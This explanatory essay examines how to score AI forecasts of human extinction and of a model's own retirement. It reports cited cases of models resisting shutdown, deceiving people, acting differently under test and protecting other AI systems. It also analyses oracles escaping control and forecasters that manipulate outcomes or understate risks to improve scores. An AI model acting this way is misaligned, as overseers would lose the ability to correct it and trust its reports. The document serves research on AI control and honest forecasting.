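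The gap disappears if every path to extinction begins with a timely warning. Suppose the scorer holds the review early if a warning appears. The forecaster gives a warning a 20% chance, and reviewers would say 42% after a warning and 2% without one. She expects their answer to average 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%, so her best report is her true probability. In the formula, e is now zero. The warning must come early enough for her to receive and use the money. A path with only an hour's warning counts as sudden.

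A scorer can also reduce e by setting an earlier review date. If the 6 percentage points of sudden risk are spread evenly from 2026 to 2050, the forecaster's best report is 7.2% for a review in 2038 and 9.1% for one in 2030. But reviewers in 2030 will have learned less, so their figure may mostly reflect the opinions of 2026. Correcting the report afterwards requires knowing e, and nobody can score a forecast of e. For example, a report of 4.3% implies a total risk of 10% if e is 6%, but 7.1% if e is 3%.

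The reviewers also need a reason to be honest. If their payment depends on another review, they too will leave out the risk of extinction before that review. If there were a review every year until 2100, each paid according to the next, the last reviewers would know that humanity had reached the deadline and would say 0%. The reviewers in 2099 would expect this and also say 0%, and so on back to the present. A bet on the market price in 2040 has the same weakness if traders in 2040 are also betting on extinction. The scorer needs somebody at the end of the chain who will answer honestly without being scored. A comment on Fox's essay suggests waiting until 2040 and then asking 20 younger people with a reputation for good judgement which sort of advanced AI they expect first.

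### What survivors would say was right

Reviewers could instead estimate what probability people should have given the event in the past, as in the Manifold market with a poll of experts promised for 2100. The deadline in its question is 2075, so the experts will know that the event didn't happen. They could still say that people in 2023 faced a 10% risk and were lucky. If they judged that risk well, using only the evidence available in 2023, the forecaster's best report would be 10%, however much of the risk was sudden.

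Survivors will also have learned things since the forecast, and what they learn depends on having survived. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to carry a 19% or a 1% risk of extinction, so her overall probability is 10%. If survivors discover the true risk and report it, she expects them to say 19% in 45% of the cases where they exist and 1% in the other 55%, for an average of 9.1%. Now suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 90% and a 90% chance that it is 1.1%. Her overall probability is still 10%, but survivors would report only 2.1% on average, because there is only a 10% chance of any survivors in the dangerous case.

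If θ is the risk that survivors would name once they knew the facts, each possible θ counts in proportion to the chance of surviving it, 1 − θ. The average answer is then

p − Var(θ) / (1 − p),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ in the forecaster's own beliefs. The shortfall is small if she thinks everyone faces a similar, moderate risk whatever the facts turn out to be. It is largest if she thinks that humanity is either almost certainly doomed or almost certainly safe, which is roughly how some people see the problem of aligning AI.

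Hindsight can lower the survivors' answer further, since people easily dismiss a danger that came to nothing. They may also have survived because nobody built the AI systems in question, and would then know little more than people do now about how those systems would have behaved. However, many people still think the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was very dangerous, although it ended without a nuclear war. A forecaster paid according to the survivors' judgement has to guess how they will weigh such things, and the forecast she reports will include that guess.

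## What changes when the forecaster is an AI that can affect the outcome?

The bias formula assumes that a forecaster's report changes neither the probability of the event nor her chance of being paid. Most work on scoring rules makes a similar assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person who pays can influence the event. That assumption is reasonable for a person forecasting rain, but an AI system may influence the events it forecasts by advising governments, answering millions of people, or acting in the world itself.

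An AI forecaster that can affect the outcome can have two faults, and correcting one may not correct the other. It may report a probability that differs from its own estimate, for example by reporting a 0% chance of extinction when it estimates 20%. It may also gain by making the event more or less likely, for example if it reports its true estimate of 20% but would get a better total score if everyone died.

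### What resolved questions can teach

No question about human extinction has ever resolved yes, and none can while people are alive to write the training data. Suppose a developer trained a model on 1,000 questions asking whether humanity would be extinct by the end of a given month. All would resolve no, so training would push the model's forecasts towards 0%, however large the risk had been.

Leaving such questions out of training avoids the push, but the model's answer then depends entirely on how well it generalises from other events. It can still learn from those events how often experts' warnings come true, how fast risks grow when nobody acts on them, and that a narrow event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. It can also learn from the ends of companies, states, languages and species, which have yes cases because somebody outside survived to record them.

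The record of disasters that threatened all of humanity is more misleading. Suppose half of all disasters that kill a tenth of humanity go on to kill everyone. Any record people can read contains only the other half, so a model would learn that such disasters always stop short of extinction.

Chandak and colleagues found that training their model on news questions also improved its calibration on other popular benchmarks. This suggests that a model can learn to match its confidence to the evidence in general. But, as with a forecasting site's calibration record, good scores on ordinary questions would not show whether a model should give extinction this century a 1% or a 30% chance.

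### A constant that changes the preferred outcome

Suppose an AI forecaster has 100 pending questions and expects a Brier penalty of 0.15 on each. If each score is the negative of the penalty, the forecaster expects a total of −15 when the questions resolve. If humanity dies out first, nobody scores the questions and the total is 0. A forecaster that cares only about this total therefore prefers extinction. If the developer adds 1 to every score, the expected total rises to 85, and the forecaster prefers that people survive to score the questions.

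The constant has no effect on honesty. In the notation of the bias formula, adding c to both scores adds

c · (p · w1 · v1 + (1 − p) · w0 · v0)

to what the forecaster expects. This term does not contain the report r, so the best report stays the same. It does contain p, w1 and w0, so the constant matters to a forecaster that can change those quantities. An action that raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.15 points to the forecaster without the added 1, as much as avoiding the whole expected penalty on one question. With the added 1, the same action costs 0.85 points.

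The extinction question contributes almost nothing to this preference, because a forecaster that reports 0% on it expects no penalty whether or not people survive. The −15 comes from its forecasts of elections, prices and other ordinary events.

The same arithmetic gives human forecasters a reason to skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster with an average Brier penalty of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. She can avoid this by skipping the question, but a powerful AI might instead be able to stop its pending questions from resolving.

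Some training rewards already have a baseline that favours resolution. In part of the reward used by Chandak and colleagues, the model names an answer and gives a probability q that it is correct. It gets 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If it reports q honestly, its expected reward is q², which is never negative. A model trying to maximise its total reward would therefore have an incentive to make its questions resolve, but also to make the world more predictable, since the expected reward rises from 0.25 when q is 50% to 0.81 when q is 90%.

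### Do current models care about future scores?

A training score only adjusts the model's weights, unlike money paid to a person, and the result may be a model that forecasts well without pursuing further scores. Sempere and Lawsen similarly note that a forecasting platform offers incentives to people who already have goals, whereas reinforcement learning shapes a system from scratch.

Training on past events also gives a model no practice at changing outcomes. News organisations had reported every outcome in Chandak and colleagues' dataset before the model made its forecast, so the model could not improve its score by affecting the event. A live system like Han and colleagues', which trains on the next day's news, could in principle reward a model for affecting events if people read its forecasts.

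The added constant is even less relevant to current training. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so the constant cancels and changes no weights. It could affect only a model that had learned in some other way how its scores are calculated, and had learned to seek a higher total.

A model might nevertheless come to steer outcomes. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes four routes:

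- The model may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets may keep the models whose predictions turn out best, including those that helped to make themselves true.
- A model trained only on historical data may carry over a goal of scoring well to a setting where it can influence events.
- Developers may create powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training.

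There is some evidence that current models pursue goals their developers did not specify. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of models deceiving people, behaving differently when they detect a test, and resisting shutdown when a task is unfinished. But resisting shutdown to finish a task is different from wanting future forecasts to be scored, and almost any goal could lead a model to behave differently when it detects a test.

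Some of this behaviour may have nothing to do with reward. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that models may imitate human drives from their training text, citing a model that breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems even though this doesn't seem to help with the user's goal. The evidence that models can acquire unintended goals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any model values the sum of its future forecasting scores. Only a model that values that sum would prefer extinction in the example.

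### A forecast that causes a bank run

A prediction that changes the chance of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the AI announces p, the probability of a run becomes

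f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1) · (p − 0.6) · (p − 0.9).

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, equal the event's probability once they are announced. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because the forecaster still believes the number after publishing it. The table gives the expected Brier penalty for these three forecasts and two others.

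| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best expected score by forecasting a 100% chance of a run. That forecast is false, since the bank still has a 5.4% chance of avoiding one. It also makes a run far more likely than a forecast of 10% would. A proper scoring rule penalizes the gap between the forecast and the actual probability, but it also gives better expected scores when outcomes are easier to predict. A forecaster with enough influence can therefore improve its expected score with a slightly inaccurate forecast that makes the outcome more predictable.

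Weak influence also distorts reports. Suppose a forecaster's honest figure, the one that would be true if announced, is 20%, and each ten points announced above or below it move the real probability by one point in the same direction. The best report under the Brier score is then 16.3%, which makes the real probability 19.6%. If the honest figure is 5%, the best report is 0%. The distortion reverses if people respond to a warning by reducing the danger. If the influence is equally strong but in the opposite direction, a forecaster whose honest figure is 20% does best by reporting 22.5%, which lowers the real probability to 19.8%. These results assume that the scorer can observe either outcome, so they exclude the additional bias from missing payments.

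### Scoring rules for influential forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem entirely. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, reports can influence events in a way that makes another report score better, even if the fixed point is the only honest report. They also prove that if the relation between reports and probabilities is a random smooth function from a broad class, the probability that the best report is both honest and strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

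The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. Under the Brier score for a yes/no question, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most half the slope of f, which is how many points the real probability moves for each one-point change in the report. If the slope is 0.2, the error can be up to ten percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random relations between reports and probabilities on questions with five outcomes. The best report differed from the resulting probabilities by an average distance of 0.10 (the square root of the summed squared gaps).

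For yes/no questions, a scorer who knows an upper limit on the slope can choose a rule that makes the error as small as she likes, but the stakes become extremely uneven. With a slope of up to 1 and an allowed distance of 0.01, one such rule makes precision near 67% about 130,000 times as important as precision near 50%. Every rule that achieves this accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. If there are several fixed points, the forecaster still prefers the highest or the lowest, so it might honestly forecast a bank run that it chose to cause. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a narrower model with yes/no forecasts and audits.

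A developer can instead change how the forecaster learns. In one method, the program repeatedly calculates the probability that resulted from the last forecast and trains the model to match it as a fixed target. If the newspaper's first forecast is 50%, the next is 47.6% and the sequence falls to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% leads to a rise to 90%. In both cases the final forecast matches the probability that results from it, and the model never compares the two results to see which would score better. But the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to fail, so a developer who cares about the bank would still have to intervene.

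### Competing predictors

Many forecasts influence events because a decision maker uses them to choose an action. The decision maker can ask for the chance of success under each action, but this gives the forecaster a reason to lie about the best one. Hudson retells an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker chooses the first action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

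Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors and scoring each by its own proper score minus the average score of the others. Choosing a more predictable action raises every predictor's proper score equally, so none gains by influencing the choice. If all the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision maker can find her preferred action and get an honest forecast for it in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that only a zero-sum rule can achieve this without building in preferences among particular outcomes.

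In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately let models benefit from their influence during training. Models trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions, while models trained on the zero-sum score did not. Zero-sum training also removed steering that a model had already learned, and could do so faster than training in a setting where the model had no influence. Hudson leaves predictors with different information to further theoretical work, although his experiments included some disagreement.

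Zero-sum scoring also removes much of the preference for extinction in the earlier example. In equilibrium every predictor expects a score of zero, which is also the value of a world where nobody is scored. This balance is easy to upset. If a developer adds 1 to each predictor's score, each predictor again gains from resolution. If a predictor expects to lose to its rival by 0.02 on each of 100 questions, it expects a score of −2 from resolution and slightly prefers extinction.

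The competition doesn't correct the report on extinction. If humanity survives, a predictor that gave extinction a probability of r gets its rival's squared report minus r². If humanity dies out, the predictor gets nothing. Its best report is therefore still zero, whatever its rival reports.

### An oracle that learns only from unread answers

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle aims to escape its restrictions and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to let it out. They therefore propose a "counterfactual oracle", which gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

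After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether to hide the answer from people. Usually the answer is not hidden, and the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads it. Occasionally the answer is hidden permanently, and an automated system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. The oracle is rewarded only when its answer can't influence the world, so it does best by reporting the probability of the event given that nobody reads its answer.

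Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network forecast 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it had learned to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

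People may want a warning to give the risk of disaster if nobody hears the warning. If that risk is 20%, and acting on the warning would lower it to 12%, the oracle's objective is to report 20%, provided somebody can always observe the outcome.

Erasing the answer does not remove the survival bias. The draw stops the oracle from causing extinction through its answer, but a pandemic or another developer's AI system could still kill everyone before the automated system gives the reward. The chance of erasure multiplies the terms for yes and no equally, so the bias factor does not change. The best answers are therefore still 0% for extinction and 2.4% in the earlier takeover example, as they were for a human forecaster.

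An automated judge that kept running after human extinction would not help a human forecaster, but it might help with an AI that values the reward signal itself, because such an AI might value the signal as much after extinction as before. The judge would need power, an information source that could distinguish extinction from a failed connection, and protection from whatever had killed everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke's judge takes the outcome from a source chosen in advance, and most such sources need people to maintain them.

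Erasure also means that people sometimes lose an answer that could have saved them. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasure happens only inside the world model that the system uses for planning. People could then read every answer, but the answers' accuracy would depend on that model, which the system would have to learn from data that includes no cases of human extinction.

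Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to hide a persuasive argument in its answer, but a single number was enough to cause the bank run.

### Predictors without a stake in the outcome

All these designs assume a forecaster that tries to maximize a score, but Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators want to build one that doesn't. They proposed this system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would produce theories that explain its observations, and another would use those theories to calculate the probability of an answer to a question. The system would have no lasting goals and could act only by reporting probabilities.

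Critics doubted that the line between predictors and agents was so sharp. Raymond D argued that a powerful system that forms hypotheses about the world would probably also form some about itself, and that errors in its world model could have the same effect as lasting goals. One example in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the forum LessWrong is an AI that classifies chess moves by quality and becomes a chess player once somebody labels its outputs "moves".

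A defender answered that training methods lie on a spectrum. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly be an agent, while one trained only on its immediate answers is much less likely to become one. Someone replied that the safer method might need more computing power to reach the same ability, which could bring back some of the danger. The 2025 proposal concedes that a user could create an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Bengio later told the interviewer Wiblin that he could have explained the "non-agentic" idea better, and that in the short term such a predictor could help monitor existing agents.

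Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper focuses on how to train the predictor. Under its central requirement, consequence-invariance, developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor according to what happens after people use its answers. They may add those events to the data for a later model, but only as observations to explain. The predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers without having been selected for causing them.

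To deal with performative predictions, the predictor would estimate how likely the event would be after each possible announcement. A separate program would then look for announced probabilities that match the probabilities they produce. In the bank example, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%, and choose between them using criteria that people had written and audited. A criterion favouring safety would select 10%, so the choice between a quiet week and a bank run would no longer depend on the score.

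Bengio and colleagues support the design with a theorem that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the share of predictors that are dangerous before training favours some over others, measured at the level of training error where that share is largest. The second is the most by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by at most a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, and training never rewards it for doing so. The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by missing data, such as a forecast that leads a government to neglect a real threat.

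*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, raises the more practical objection that an honest answer to a question about curing cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The post also argues that a system that can't experiment will struggle to tell causes from correlations and will fall behind its rivals. A commenter replied that it could learn much about causes from the order of events and from how people describe them. The 2026 paper specifies what its data processing must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for achieving it.

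For a question about extinction, the design has a clear advantage over scoring rules because nobody has to wait for the outcome. The training target is the probability that follows from the system's starting assumptions and a fixed set of data, so it doesn't depend on whether humanity survives. The system would also record "an expert said the risk is 10%" as a fact about the expert and treat the size of the risk as a separate unknown, which should make it less likely to repeat the most common figure in its data.

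But the target can itself be wrong. Bengio and colleagues require that the causal mechanisms behind future events have already operated in past ones. An engineered pandemic may meet this requirement, since diseases have spread before, but nobody has seen AI systems more capable than people take control from them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. If the data are insufficient, even a perfectly honest predictor could estimate the risk poorly.

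## How can a model be scored on its own shutdown or retraining?

When a developer replaces a model, people survive and know the outcome, but the score may never reach the system that made the forecast. Developers control much of this process, so they have remedies that are not available for forecasts of extinction.

### What counts as a reward

A training reward changes a model's weights regardless of the model's goals or its information about the reward, so any bias comes from which forecasts the developer includes in the training data.

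A deployed model usually has fixed weights, so its forecasts don't change the model, whether or not the developer replaces it. But a model that had learned to seek high scores might still expect to be scored and report whatever number it thought would score best. That number would depend on when the model believed scoring took place, even if that belief was wrong.

A developer could also promise a benefit, such as a donation to a cause the model favours. The developer can provide this without training the model, even after the model is out of service. The promise affects the forecast only if the model wants the benefit and expects the developer to provide it.

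### A 60% chance of replacement

Suppose a model believes there is a 60% chance that its developer will replace it within 90 days. The developer always scores the forecast if the model is still in service after 90 days, but only one time in five if it has been replaced. The model's odds of replacement are 3 to 2 and the bias factor is 0.2, so its best report has odds of 3 to 10, or about 23%. If the developer never scores replaced models, the best report is zero.

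Training on the same records would produce the same bias in a model that has no preferences. Out of 1,000 such forecasts, about 600 come from models that the developer later replaces, and the developer scores 120 of these. It also scores all 400 forecasts from the models it keeps. Replacement therefore occurs in 120 of 520 scored cases, or 23%, compared with about 60% of all cases.

When models are replaced through shutdown or retraining, the developer decides what share of them to score, so it can correct the bias by scoring a random fifth and counting each score five times. Scoring every forecast is simpler and takes little work once the forecasts are on file.

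### How soon do developers replace models?

The table lists seven retirements announced in 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page. Service life runs from the date in the model's name, which can be somewhat earlier than its release.

| Model | Notice | Retirement | Days of notice | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 | 13 months |
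| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | 15 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 16 months |
| o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 20 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 | 21 months |

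These lifespans are longer than the 6 to 12 months that *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites from websites that track retirements. It gives the earlier range as 18 to 24 months.

On a random day in a model's 14-month service life, the chance that it will be retired within 90 days is about 21%. But Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, so a model without notice can be retired within 90 days only if Anthropic announces it in the next 30. The chance of that on a random day before the notice is about 8%, while after the notice, retirement within 90 days is nearly certain. A 60% forecast would therefore be unusual, though it might suit a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had promised to keep until at least 15 October 2026 and which was still in service in early December with no retirement date.

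### Getting the score to the model

The developer can score a forecast during the notice period, before the model goes out of service. The question can be whether the developer will announce the model's retirement within 90 days, rather than whether it will retire the model in that time. If the developer makes the announcement, the model will still be running when the answer is known.

This fails when a developer has to act quickly. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models (although GPT-4.1 got three), but makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns. Suppose the 60% chance of replacement consists of a 55% chance with notice and a 5% chance without. If the developer scores the forecast in every case except sudden replacement, the model's best report is 55/95, or about 58%, instead of 60%. The error is small here, but it would be large for a model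 whose developer was likely to shut it down in an emergency.

A developer could fix the retirement date when it releases the model. The model would then have no reason to influence the date through its forecast, but there would be nothing to forecast. Anthropic's "not sooner than" dates set only the earliest possible retirement, so the actual date is still uncertain.

Another remedy is to ask about a different model's retirement. This works if the forecaster is equally likely to remain in service whichever way the question resolves, but developers often retire related models together. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1, o4-mini and three other models for shutdown on the same day, 23 October 2026. Suppose a model thinks a related model has a 60% chance of being retired, and expects to be retired itself in 90% of the cases where the other model is retired and 10% of the cases where the other model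 stays. If the developer scores only models in service, the forecaster can expect its best score by reporting 14%. Asking a model from another developer should avoid most of this problem. People usually don't need to ask the model facing retirement, unless they want something that only it might know.

A developer can also keep the forecast and train a successor on the question. Training usually adjusts the probability of answers produced by the model being trained, so the successor would first make its own forecast, using only the information available to the old model at the time. A successor trained on all 1,000 cases would learn a replacement rate of 60% instead of 23%. This corrects the training data even if the old model's goals do not involve its successor. However, the successor might not apply this rate to its own retirement, and the developer might have changed how long it keeps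 models.

Finally, the developer could apply the missing update to an archived checkpoint (a saved copy of the old weights). This helps only if somebody runs the old model again, which developers sometimes do. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The question "Will Anthropic retire Opus 3?" would therefore resolve yes, while "Will Anthropic stop running Opus 3?" would resolve no.

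### Does a successor's reward motivate the earlier model?

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being replaced. The developer scores its forecast of that event either way, but gives the points to the successor if the model is replaced. If the model values its successor's points as much as its own, its best report is the true 60%. If it values them one-fifth as much, its best report is 23%, and if it places no value on them, its best report is zero. The developer cannot tell from a report of 23% whether the model considers replacement unlikely or places little value on its successor's points.

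The effect of a reward could depend heavily on what the model values. A model that cared about its exact weights would gain nothing from a successor's reward, but might value an update to its archived checkpoint. One that cared about the whole line of versions could value both. A model that valued accurate forecasts for their own sake would need no reward.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses a similar problem for models that secretly work against their developers. Such a model might hope that a successor would pursue the same goals, but if those goals concern only itself, an equally selfish successor will be no use to it. Redwood Research expects many misaligned models to be selfish in this way or unsure what they would value after reflection.

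*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with one of five things: their weights, their accumulated context, their line of checkpoints, their objective or their preferences. The researchers gave these models scenarios in which a maintainer proposed to permanently end one of the five, and measured how often each model rejected the proposal. A developer could use similar scenarios to estimate whether a successor's reward would matter to a model, although the model's answers may not predict how it would forecast for a reward.

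Related tests measure whether models resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. But researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by telling them that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, so their resistance is only weak evidence that they valued their own survival.

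Researchers appear not to have published any test in which models forecast their own retirement and the forecasts were checked. A developer could run one at little cost by asking many copies of a model for the probability that the model will be retired. It would tell half of the copies that every forecast will be scored, and the other half that only forecasts from models still in service will be scored. If the second half gave lower probabilities, that would be evidence that the model was adjusting its forecasts to the scoring.

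### Paying a model for being shut down

A model that expects rewards from staying in service has a reason to avoid replacement, and adding a constant to its scores can change which outcome it prefers. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposes removing this reason by adding utility to the outcome the model would otherwise avoid. He imagines a person with a detonator who will destroy an AI if it misbehaves. The AI would normally want to take control of the detonator. If it expects 10 units of utility from continuing to run and 2 if the explosives go off, adding 8 units in the second case makes the two outcomes equally good, so the AI gains nothing by changing their probabilities.

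A similar correction to the reward can make a model neutral about retraining. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an agent whose developer replaces one reward function with another. If the agent could have received 10 under the old function and expects 4 under the new one, it receives a correction of 6 at the changeover. It therefore has no reason to resist the change or prepare for it. However, the arrangement is unstable, because the agent would not expect to lose anything by deleting the correction.

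The compensation also has to cover the right loss. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that compensates the AI with the value it expects once it has reached a state where people can press its shutdown button. The AI may still avoid that state if it gains even slightly by doing so. *Human Control* (2023) adds that an indifferent AI does not prepare for shutdown instructions, so it may build other systems that ignore them. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem generally reduce performance a lot, and that the evidence does not yet show whether this loss is worth accepting.

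These rewards can also remove the incentive to forecast honestly. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent gets the same fixed reward whenever some event occurs, and cannot affect the event's probability, it will act as if the event were impossible. They propose this as a way to make agents ignore an event. But giving a model a fixed reward when it is replaced, instead of its score, would make 0% its best forecast of replacement, just as a fixed score for extinction makes 0% the best forecast of extinction.

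Compensating the model according to its own forecast removes its incentive to forecast honestly. Under the Brier score, a model that reports a 60% chance of replacement gets a penalty of 0.16 if the developer replaces it and 0.36 if it stays, so this question alone gives it a slight preference for replacement. The developer could remove that preference by giving a replaced model the score it would have received had it stayed. But the penalty for a report of r is then r² in both cases, so the model does best by reporting zero, whatever it believes.

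The developer can avoid this by calculating the adjustment from somebody else's forecast, m. If the developer replaces the model, it adds 1 − 2m to the model's score. With m at 60%, this deducts 0.2, so a model that reports 60% gets a penalty of 0.36 whether or not it is replaced. The adjustment doesn't depend on the model's report, so a model that believes 60% still does best by reporting 60%. If m is wrong, the model may have an incentive to seek or avoid replacement, but its best report doesn't change.

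The same problem affects compensation for the future rewards a model would lose. If the developer asks the model how many points it expects to lose and awards it that many, the model gains by exaggerating. Armstrong assumes that people can inspect and change the AI's utility function, so they don't have to rely on what it reports. Today's language models have no utility function that a developer can look up.

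### Promises to retired models

A developer can reward a model after retiring it only if the developer still has the weights, or if the model cares about something outside itself. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on those preferences. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi wrote that he had seen no other AI developer go as far.

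*Model weight preservation* describes the promise as a welcome precedent but expresses doubt that storage directly benefits a model. *On model weight preservation* objects that a sufficiently dangerous model might have to be destroyed completely, because somebody could steal the weights or the model could copy itself elsewhere. A model that expected this kind of shutdown would also expect no later score, so its best report would understate the probability of shutdown in the cases where its forecast might matter most.

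Other proposals would pay models for information. Redwood Research suggests that a developer donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests, and hold most of it in escrow. Once the world was stable and people had better tools for inspecting old models, investigators would decide whether the model had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* also proposes compensating a model that revealed its own misalignment and lost its deployment as a result. Developers would have to save the model's weights, and preferably the conversation, to make this possible. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into a policy a company could adopt, with special markers around statements the company guarantees to be true. The draft states an intention to compensate models but makes no firm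 commitment.

Models have reason to doubt such offers, since researchers often put them in invented situations. If a model doubts the promise equally whether or not the developer replaces it, the doubt weakens the incentive but cancels out of the bias formula. It is also unclear how much models respond to payment. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who offered Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to unwanted tasks, in some cases with up to $4,000 for causes it chose. It accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work, did.

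All these payments depend on people remaining in charge long enough to make them. Suppose a model thinks people will be able to pay in 90% of the cases where the developer replaces it and 60% of the cases where it doesn't, perhaps because it considers itself dangerous. The bias factor is then 1.5, so if the model believes it has a 60% chance of being replaced, its best report is 69%. Deferred payment also gives the model a stake in people keeping control, which Redwood Research counts as an advantage because it gives the model a reason to cooperate. But if the developer asks the same model how likely AI systems are to take control from people, and can pay only if they don't, the model's best report is zero.
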